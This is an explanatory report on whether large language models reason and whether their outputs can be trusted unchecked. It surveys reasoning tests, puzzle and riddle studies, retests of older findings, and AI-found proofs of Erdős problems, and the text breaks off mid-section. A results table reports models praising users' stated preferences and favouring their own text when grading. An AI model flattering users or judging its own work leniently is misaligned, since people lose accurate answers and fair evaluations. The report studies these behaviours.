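# Whether large language models reason, and whether their outputs can be trusted without human review

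## What is being claimed about reasoning, bias and hallucination?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models. Despite years of rapid improvement, it is still unsettled whether LLMs reason or only match patterns, and whether anyone can safely act on their outputs without checking them first. Researchers and companies give confident answers in both directions, and they often use the same words to mean different things.

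### How a model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, gives the example "To be or not to", after which a model might assign "be" the highest probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce text as long as an essay. Many products pick partly at random among the likelier tokens, so the same question can get different answers.

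The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge body of websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to make that token a little more probable. The standard penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A p of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident errors get the largest penalties. The formula does not measure whether a statement is true, so a falsehood that people repeat often changes the weights just as a commonplace truth does.

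Nearly all current LLMs use a design called the transformer, whose main mechanism, attention, lets the model combine information from different parts of the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the model to connect "it" with "class".

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it on example requests with good responses. After that, they train it on responses that people have ranked, to make the outputs people preferred more likely. This last step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of its attempts, without showing it the right move each time.

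A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The idea began as a prompting technique in 2022, when researchers found that LLMs did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included worked examples or just the instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first prominent model trained to do this. This training suits mathematics and programming especially well because a program can check whether a proof or a piece of code is correct and reward the model accordingly.

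The extra text can help, most likely because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and some problems need more consecutive steps than fit into one pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input to the next pass. Millière and Buckner cite formal work showing that this enlarges the class of problems a transformer can solve. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes models that write out such steps as a fundamental shift. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, sees them as LLMs with more specific training and "no extra magic" (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). Both descriptions could be right, because the machinery is the same but the results on hard problems are much better.

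### Errors, bias and checking

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia has made a factual error, meaning that its answer conflicts with the world. A faithfulness error is a conflict with the source the model was given, such as a summary that gives a lease's 30-day notice period as 60 days. One can occur without the other. If a lease misstates the law, for example, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake.

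Developers address hallucination in several ways. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and gives them to the model to answer from. Abstention means declining to answer or stating that the answer is not known. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. This helps users decide which answers to check, but it doesn't remove errors.

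In this report, bias means a systematic tilt in a model's outputs, whether towards a social group, an opinion, the user's own view or text the model itself wrote. This definition is broader than everyday usage because the research covers all of these.

Human review means a qualified person checks each output before anyone acts on it. Its known weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

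### Three meanings of "reason"

In the most familiar sense, to reason is to reach a sound conclusion through steps that each follow from the ones before. This standard applies to the output, so a reader can check a proof line by line without knowing who or what wrote it.

Researchers who test models often want to know instead whether the model applies a rule that holds in new cases. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains the idea with addition in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay from the GPT-4 period. Someone who can reason about addition can work out 23 + 37 and any other sum. Once they have learned about other number bases, they can quickly learn to add in those too. Pattern matching, by contrast, means answering based on resemblance to training examples.

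Millière and Buckner borrow a sharper version of this contrast from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from those that work the same way whatever the contents are. For example, a learned disposition to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" depends on those particular words, while the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" works for any P and Q.

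Reasoning can also mean a human-like process. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI seemed to use the word in this sense when he told Quanta Magazine that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would". Some philosophers set a very high standard for this kind of reasoning. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker draws an inference only if they take the premises to justify the conclusion. That seems to require beliefs, and whether LLMs have beliefs is disputed. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) leave open whether models reason by a human-like procedure and judge them by their outputs. They count a response as a reasoning failure when it departs significantly from logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness.

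Something can easily reason in one of these senses but not in another. A student who has memorised a proof can write out flawless linked steps but be unable to solve a slightly different problem. A simple computer program can apply a rule to endless new inputs without any human-like process inside it.

Part of the dispute over whether LLMs reason is verbal, since two researchers could agree about every experiment and still disagree because they define reasoning differently. Millière and Buckner find the case for LLM reasoning "somewhat tenuous" on accounts that require beliefs and a personal grasp of reasons. They find growing evidence that transformers can qualify in principle, if not in practice, on accounts that require only the right kind of transition between internal states. These less demanding accounts also differ. One requires sentence-like internal representations and a logical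 rule that preserves truth. Another, designed to include animals without language, accepts judgements of similarity over something like a mental map, provided that the procedure generalises.

Researchers disagree about the facts as well as the definition. Even those who define reasoning as applying a rule to new cases disagree about whether a given model does it. The argument over Apple's 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking" is one well-known example.

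### Why "statistical" does not settle it

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that an LLM cannot reason because it is a statistical next-word predictor. They find two mistakes in it. The argument leaves out the later stages of training, which optimise the model for things other than predicting text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection, for example, favoured whatever helped organisms leave descendants, but that does not describe how an eye works.

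"Statistical" describes how developers trained the model, while "reasoning", at least in the rule sense, describes what the trained model computes. The definitions therefore allow a statistical procedure to find a rule, if having the rule is a good way to lower the penalty. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner report, researchers trained models only on text in which subject and verb stood next to each other. The models still got verb agreement right in new sentences where many words came in between, which they couldn't have done just by copying the nearest familiar pattern.

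This argument refutes a supposed proof that LLMs cannot reason, but it does not show that they do. Training matters to some extent, since small models trained on tidy data can learn rules that a commercial LLM, trained on much more varied text, may not learn or may not use. There are also mathematical limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. Within those limits, the only way to find out what a model computes is to examine the trained model.

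Vocabulary can also mislead in the other direction. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", which he called "wishful mnemonics", and then took the name as evidence of the ability. He suggested renaming such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. The same complaint applies to "reasoning model" and "chain of thought". Kambhampati and his co-authors argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026) that such names confuse people about what the models are. This report uses the terms only as labels for a kind of training and a kind of text, without implying anything about what happens inside the models.

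### The critics' claim

The critics' most famous phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, with no reference to meaning. Their argument, which was more about meaning than memory, was that training data contains only the form of language, so a model has no access to what the words are about and no intention to communicate anything. Readers supply the coherence, because people can hardly help reading fluent text as if someone meant it. The paper was about BERT and GPT-3, which came well before today's reasoning models. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) recalls watching the phrase spread on social media for five years.

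People now often use the phrase to mean that LLMs recite their training data. That is literally false, because although LLMs memorise some passages word for word, they also produce text that appears nowhere in the data. Millière and Buckner set out a better version of the claim, in terms of interpolation and extrapolation, which is that LLMs succeed on problems close enough to what they have seen and fail unpredictably on others. On this view, the training data covers so much that nearly every test people think to set is close enough, so even a system without general rules should get impressive scores. Kambhampati calls the mechanism "approximate retrieval".

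The strongest claim about bias is that it is built in at several levels, so no single fix can remove it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the internet over-represents people in privileged positions, and that a model trained on their writing reproduces their assumptions and can amplify them. The phrase "woman doctor", for instance, implies that doctors are normally men. Song and colleagues trace a different group of biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first in a prompt, to three sources. Human text contains errors of judgement, the transformer's design favours some orderings whatever the data contains because each position can draw only on earlier text, and training on human rankings passes on the rankers' biases. They add that biases reduced in one setting often reappear in another and are hard to eliminate fully. This supports the claim that the biases are persistent,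 but showing that they are inherent would require an argument that no change to data, design or training could reduce them to a level that doesn't matter.

### The vendors' claim

Vendors, the companies that sell models or products built on them, make a claim that is largely independent of all this. The strongest version of their argument is that a bare LLM hallucinates because it answers from whatever its weights retained. A well-built product instead fetches passages from a trusted collection, has the model answer only from those, links each statement to its passage and abstains when it finds no support. Vendors conclude that errors then become so rare, or so easy to spot, that a customer can rely on the output. Some marketing has claimed to eliminate hallucinations entirely. LexisNexis, for example, has used the term "hallucination-free" for its legal research product.

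This is a reasonable engineering argument, and accepting it doesn't require believing that the model understands law. But its strength depends on which errors have been eliminated. Links to real documents rule out invented ones, but a real document may not support the sentence that cites it, or may itself be wrong. Abstention also has a drawback, since a product that declined every question would never hallucinate but would be useless. A claim of this kind therefore needs both an error rate and an answer rate, measured on questions like the customer's own.

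### Three questions that people run together

How a model works, what it can do and how often it is wrong are separate questions, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. A pocket calculator is extremely reliable at arithmetic, but hardly anyone would say it reasons. It does apply rules to new numbers, which counts somewhat against the view that reasoning is only rule-following. Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which seems to work even though it relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out.

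People reason, by anyone's definition, yet they make systematic errors. Psychologists have found that people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. For example, most people will see the flaw in "All roses need water; this plant needs water; so this plant is a rose" if the plant is obviously a cactus. Millière and Buckner report much the same effect in LLMs. So a model may be able to reason even though it makes errors, and showing that it can reason wouldn't make its outputs safe to use unchecked.

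The error rate is what matters to the user, but how a model works is still relevant, mainly because nobody can measure the error rate on every case in advance. Suppose a model summarises 99 of 100 standard leases correctly. That accuracy may roughly carry over to an unusual lease if the model applies rules that hold for leases in general, but it is a poor guide if the model matches patterns from familiar leases. In the second case, a firm that wants to drop human review would need to test the model on unusual leases separately, or keep a person reading those.

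## Do models fail when familiar problems are changed?

To test whether a model reasons, researchers take a problem that models usually get right, change something that leaves the method of solution intact and see whether accuracy falls. A model that applies the method should do about equally well on both versions, while one that matches patterns should do worse on the changed version because it looks less like its training examples. A firm could similarly test how a model handles unusual leases by changing one clause in a standard lease and asking for a new summary.

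### Changing the details of a question

Suppose Lena bakes 24 rolls in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, and sells them all for €2 each. She takes in (24 + 15) × 2 = €78. A researcher can turn this problem into a template, (x + y) × p, and generate as many versions as the test needs. For example, if Tomas bakes 31 muffins and then 18 more, and sells them all for €3 each, he takes in €147. The researcher can also add an irrelevant detail, such as "six of the morning rolls are rounder than the others", which leaves Lena's total at €78. But in many school problems, an extra number about the same objects has to be subtracted, so a model that relies on this pattern might remove six rolls and answer €66.

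Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this method in GSM-Symbolic, a test published in October 2024. They reported that scores varied when only names and values changed, and dropped when the numbers changed. Adding one irrelevant statement to a question lowered scores by up to 65%, they found. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a retest posted on the forum LessWrong. The Apple team took the results as evidence that models match patterns rather than reason.

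The retest covered the same 2024 version of GPT-4o, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant statements, so the retesters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy on these fell almost exactly as it had in 2024. The retesters then had GPT-5.5 remove every question whose added statement might reasonably change the answer. On the 117 that remained, the models scored 0 to 2 percentage points below their normal level, a difference that chance could explain.

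One rejected question added that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later turned out to be two-pointers, which plausibly does change his total. The equivalent in the bakery example would be "six of the morning rolls were burnt", since many people would assume that Lena couldn't sell those.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* finds that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, loses almost nothing on the audited questions, so much of the well-known drop in accuracy probably came from the questions themselves. The paper instead treats the original findings as valid for 2024 models and out of date for current ones. Its audit was done by a model, however, and a detail that leads models to subtract wrongly may also lead the auditing model to call it ambiguous. The filter would then remove the very questions that models get wrong. The drops were still indistinguishable from zero when a second, more lenient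 model kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, which eases this concern, but a human audit would be stronger evidence. Changing the numbers in a question can also lower accuracy for another reason, because larger numbers make the arithmetic harder even for someone who knows the method.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, changed the answers instead. They gave 16 LLMs multiple-choice questions in which they had replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers", a model can't answer just by associating Canberra with "capital of Australia", and has to reject all three cities. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, depending on the model. Several large, popular models did worse than random guessing,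 so they must have systematically avoided the right option.

Memorised exam questions explain only part of the drop in scores. Scores fell more on a public set of questions, which training data may well contain, than on a private set. But the models did slightly better on the private set when the questions were unmodified, and professional translation between English and Spanish made little difference. Scores fell much less for models trained specifically for reasoning, but size alone was a poor predictor of how much a model's score fell.

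The change also makes the questions harder for a student who half remembers "Canberra", because they can no longer recognise it in the list of answers. Some of the fall in scores therefore reflects shaky knowledge, but it is hard to say how much without people's scores on the same questions.

### Making the puzzle longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the benefits of training for reasoning extend by making puzzles larger while keeping their rules the same. The researchers, also at Apple, distrusted the usual mathematics exams because models may have seen the questions in training. Models had scored lower on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although people had found the 2025 exam easier.

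Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked in order of size on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To do this, the player moves the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since M(1) = 1, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. The same method works for any number of discs, but the player has to apply it far more often as discs are added. Three discs take 7 moves, 10 discs take 1,023 and 15 discs take 32,767.

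The other three puzzles grow in similar ways:

- In checker jumping, the player swaps n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In river crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

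Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

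On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models had most of their token budget left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help.

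Shojaee and colleagues concluded from this that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, at least for planning tasks. Their best evidence is probably that models failed even when given the algorithm. The models didn't have to find a method in that test, so their failure shows that they had trouble carrying one out.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. According to the news site The Decoder, Alex Lawsen later said he had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. The paper's main points are easy to check, though, and some are correct.

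One objection is that the output limit was too low for the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write down, so a complete solution for 15 discs needs roughly 328,000 tokens, about five times the limit. The longest solution that fits is for 12 discs, at about 41,000 tokens, since 13 discs need about 82,000. Failures at 13 discs or more therefore aren't evidence about the models' reasoning. But Lawsen concedes that most of the models collapsed before nine discs. The limit can't explain those failures, because eight discs take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens.

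He suggests that models cut their answers short anyway, and cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This explains some answers, but a few examples can't show how often models did this.

Small slips may explain more of the drop in accuracy on larger puzzles. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets T tokens in a row right with probability pᵀ. When p is 0.999, a five-disc solution of 310 tokens is flawless about 73% of the time, an eight-disc solution about 8% of the time and a 10-disc solution almost never. Under this assumption, accuracy collapses even though the model's grasp of the method is the same at every size. Lawsen uses the same formula to show how much strict marking lowers scores on long answers. The figures are only illustrative, because real models can correct some slips,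 and the formula doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter.

The objection about river crossing is correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. Those results should be excluded, but the mistake doesn't affect the smaller crossings or the other three puzzles.

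Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for firm statistics. More importantly, the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could produce it from memory. Still, the result rules out one explanation of the collapse, that the models had no access to the method.

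Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made a more serious version of this argument, which The Decoder summarises. He thinks it is reasonable for a model to abandon thousands of error-prone steps and offer code instead, and he sees the shorter chains of thought as a sign of good judgement. He also asks why anyone should assess the model alone, when products such as ChatGPT can run the code it writes. That seems fair for a task like the Tower of Hanoi, but running code helps less with a lease, because nobody can write a short program that reads leases correctly.

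Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose lab published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning. By this standard, the collapse is a real defect even if slips explain all of it, because an ordinary program can make 32,767 moves without an error.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the Apple results as "wrong". He told Quanta Magazine that they came from a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He may well be right about the newer models. One of them solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, though finding a proof is a different task from writing out a thousand moves without a mistake. Bubeck works for the company that sells the models, and he offered no retest of the puzzles,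 saying only that it would be interesting to revisit them. Kambhampati agrees that newer models get further before they fail, though unevenly, but he thinks they still mostly haven't learned the underlying algorithm.

### Do the old findings hold for new models?

Repeating old experiments on new models is the natural way to check claims like Bubeck's. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) did this for 50 widely cited findings. They ran each original set-up on 20 models, small and large, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to see how the effect changed with a model's release date.

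They expressed each remaining effect as a fraction of the original, so 1 means the effect is unchanged and 0 means it is gone. A finding counts as expired if the trend line had fallen to 0.2 or less by 30 September 2026. For example, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied in a 2023 study were fake. If that percentage is the effect, the finding expires once the trend falls to 11%. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent references, though some still do.

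| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters; failing at arithmetic in other number bases; missing facts in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | The reversal curse; errors on two-hop questions; trouble with instructions spread over several turns |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models that grade text favouring their own; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven "random" numbers |

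Five of the nine findings about reasoning no longer hold. One of the five, that models do badly at arithmetic in number bases other than ten, bears directly on Mitchell's addition example; models now mostly don't have this problem. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in Nature, says the findings held for an average of about 16 months after publication. The finding that models overcomplicate simple mathematics problems held for only about six weeks.

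A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", a problem researchers call the reversal curse. If the training text says only that the mayor of some town is Ada Brook, a model may correctly answer "Who is the mayor?" but be unable to say who Ada Brook is, even though anyone who understands the sentence can see that the two facts are the same. Models also have trouble with two-hop questions, which require them to combine two facts. To say where the inventor of dynamite was born, for instance, a model needs to know who he was and where that person was born. Both problems have become less severe but haven't disappeared. Queen and Zou describe them as structural limits, which is consistent with their having outlasted errors such as miscounting letters.

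The study has not been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, defends publishing this way, arguing that months of review could make the results out of date before anyone read them. He points to a journal article from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. His concern is reasonable, but no independent reviewer has yet checked how Queen and Zou chose the 50 findings or fitted the trends. A trend across many models can also hide exceptions, and Queen and Zou acknowledge that an expired effect may still be strong in a particular model.

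Retests that use well-known set-ups are weak evidence about reasoning, because by 2026 the training data of new models could easily have included the original questions and discussions of the right answers. A model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly may have learned to count letters, or it may have learned only the answer for that word. The retest of GSM-Symbolic partly avoids this problem because its irrelevant statements were new.

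### Riddles with the trick taken out

Recent models can still fail on newly written questions. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday.

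The researchers asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all 60 questions 10 times each. A separate LLM marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. The researchers also gave each of 100 adults at Princeton University three genuine and three altered riddles.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Trick answers to altered riddles |
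|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, on average | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct | 49.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct | 11.6% |

The models and the people had almost the same overall accuracy, at 67.9% and 65.8%, but they tended to make opposite mistakes. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there, while about 58% of people's errors on genuine riddles came from taking them too literally.

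Fascendini and colleagues then tested whether memory was responsible. They gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. If a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the genuine version and less likely to solve the altered one. This is stronger evidence of pattern matching than a fall in accuracy alone, because harder or vaguer wording could make the altered riddles difficult for every model but wouldn't explain why models did worse on those whose originals they had memorised.

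One possible defence is that looking for a trick is sensible, since questions that sound like riddles nearly always have one. The researchers reply that this only redescribes the behaviour, because the model still isn't checking whether this particular question needs a trick. A strategy that usually works can still give the wrong answer here. Still, the defence has some force for questions that end in "How is that possible?", because people rarely ask that about something ordinary.

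The experiment has other limits. No model wrote a chain of thought first, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. This matters a good deal because reasoning models' scores fell much less than other models' scores in the "None of the other answers" study. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much better than the rest. It answered about 91% of all the questions correctly and usually recognised when a riddle had no trick. It still did worse on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, but it mostly avoided the mistake even without a chain of thought, so the mistake isn't inevitable for LLMs.

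### Do people fail in the same way?

People mostly didn't fail on the altered riddles in the riddle experiment, but the comparison favoured them in two ways. Each person answered a mixture of genuine and altered riddles in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, while the models got each question separately and had no such hint. The researchers also left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had memorised many of them. Someone who has told the cowboy joke for years might well say "the horse is called Friday" before hearing the end of the question. A fairer test would be to teach people the original riddles first and then give them a single altered one.

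Human and model failures may be more alike on long puzzles. Someone writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake, and that wouldn't mean they didn't understand the Tower of Hanoi. The Decoder's account of Chan's argument quotes no human scores, but it includes his related point that people catch a ball using learned shortcuts instead of solving equations. However, people can usually tell when a shortcut has stopped working, and can then slow down, check their work or pick up a pencil. The reasoning models in the Apple study instead did less work just as the puzzles became too hard for them.

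### What a fall in accuracy proves

A fall in score shows at least that the original score overestimated how well the model would do on the changed questions. It doesn't show that the model has no rule. In the 2024 test, GPT-4o still answered 63% of the questions with irrelevant statements correctly, and it is unlikely to have recalled those answers from earlier copies of the questions. Chan suggests a continuum from memorising examples, through surface strategies, to broad rules. GPT-4o's partial success fits that continuum better than it fits the claim that the model reasons or the claim that it only recites. In their survey of reasoning failures, Song and colleagues likewise put inconsistent results across minor variations in a separate category, which they call robustness issues.

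A drop in accuracy on changed questions is strong evidence of pattern matching only if those questions are clear and no harder than the originals, and if the wrong answers are ones the familiar pattern would produce. The riddle study comes closest to meeting these conditions. The irrelevant statements in GSM-Symbolic probably make its questions unclear, and the Apple puzzles get longer as well as less familiar.

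A model can also keep its accuracy steady without using a general rule. Quanta Magazine reports that Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a carefully designed set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using what the researchers call surface-level "shortcuts". A model can get the right answer from a feature that happens to accompany it in every puzzle of the set, and its score then doesn't show how it would do on puzzles without that feature. This is a good reason to test many variations of a problem instead of one. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses natural variations of simple problems to look for this kind of weakness.

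For the firm with the leases, what kind of mistakes a model makes may matter as much as how many. If it errs as these models did on the altered riddles, it will tend to report the usual 30-day notice period when an otherwise standard lease requires 60. The firm needs to test the model on leases that look ordinary but differ in one important clause, because leases that look strange from the first page would not reveal this problem.

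## Can pattern matching explain solutions to new problems?

Even an altered riddle can be solved by a familiar method, and a model's training data may include thousands of texts that use it. Open research problems are a harder test of the idea that models only retrieve what is in their training data. If nobody has solved a problem, the training data can't contain the answer, so a model that solves it must have produced at least part of the answer itself.

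However, a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding those solutions was useful, but it was simply retrieval.

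Other leaks are harder to rule out. A paper from another field may contain the key technique, or earlier work may have solved all but the last step. People can also steer a model by rephrasing the question, throwing away bad attempts or choosing a problem that looks close to being solved. One dispute over outside help concerns a solution OpenAI published in September 2026 to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denied this.

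### The unit distance problem

The best-documented case is a question Erdős posed in 1946. How many pairs can be exactly 1 apart among n points on a flat sheet? Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős got more pairs at distance 1 by rescaling the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1 but eight at distance √5 (a knight's move in chess), because 5 = 1² + 2². If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of √5, those eight are at distance 1. The distance √65 gives 16 neighbours, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Choosing better distances for larger grids yields about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs among n points, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

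In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased, general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Although this exponent is small, n^0.014 grows without limit as n increases, and is about 25 when n is 10¹⁰⁰.

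The construction starts by treating each grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. Two points are 1 apart if their difference has size 1. The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems that contain many more numbers of size 1, then projected them onto the plane.

OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knows the number theory involved, to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter proof that nine mathematicians, including Litt and Sawin, worked out from the model's version. They write that the model produced the original in one shot, and that people then improved only the exposition, using OpenAI's Codex. So there is little sign that anyone steered the model during the proof. But OpenAI chose to run the model on a collection of Erdős problems,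 and announced the one that worked.

It is harder to check how the model found the proof. OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced using Codex, although Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. A summary can list the main ideas, but outsiders can't use it to count the dead ends or see how closely each step followed a published argument.

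### How much was already in print?

Much of what the proof uses was already known. Number theorists had long known how to build the number systems it needs, and one published version of the construction was stronger than the one the model used. Another step resembles an argument from an unrelated problem. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, complains that the model's paper doesn't properly cite this earlier work. She believes the right experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one.

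Nobody had done so, which Bloom thinks is understandable. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something nearly everyone believed, persist in generalising Erdős's grid and know a specialised branch of number theory.

Sawin gives the strongest evidence that the proof took more than looking things up. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one new number system and use larger and larger numbers from it. This gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The model instead kept the size of the numbers bounded and moved through an infinite sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried a related approach and failed. Arul Shankar considers the model capable of "original ingenious ideas".

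Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The first hint for this proof is to look for a counterexample, and a later one is to try a sequence of number systems. He guesses that the full list is fairly short, so this may be the kind of problem that suits AI, where broad knowledge and patience matter more than a major new idea. But he expects AI to soon solve many problems whose solutions nobody can explain away like this.

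Another company's model repeated the result, which makes luck a less likely explanation. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) used software that coordinates many AI agents to run Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the model arrived at the same central approach and wrote a 22-page draft. However, the developers already knew that the conjecture was false, so their choice of problem was itself a hint.

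The case shows that models can do more than reproduce answers they have seen. They may still be recombining known methods, as human mathematicians often do.

### Sixty-eight open problems and a fixed budget

A single success is little evidence of how often models succeed. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more systematic test by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were still unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

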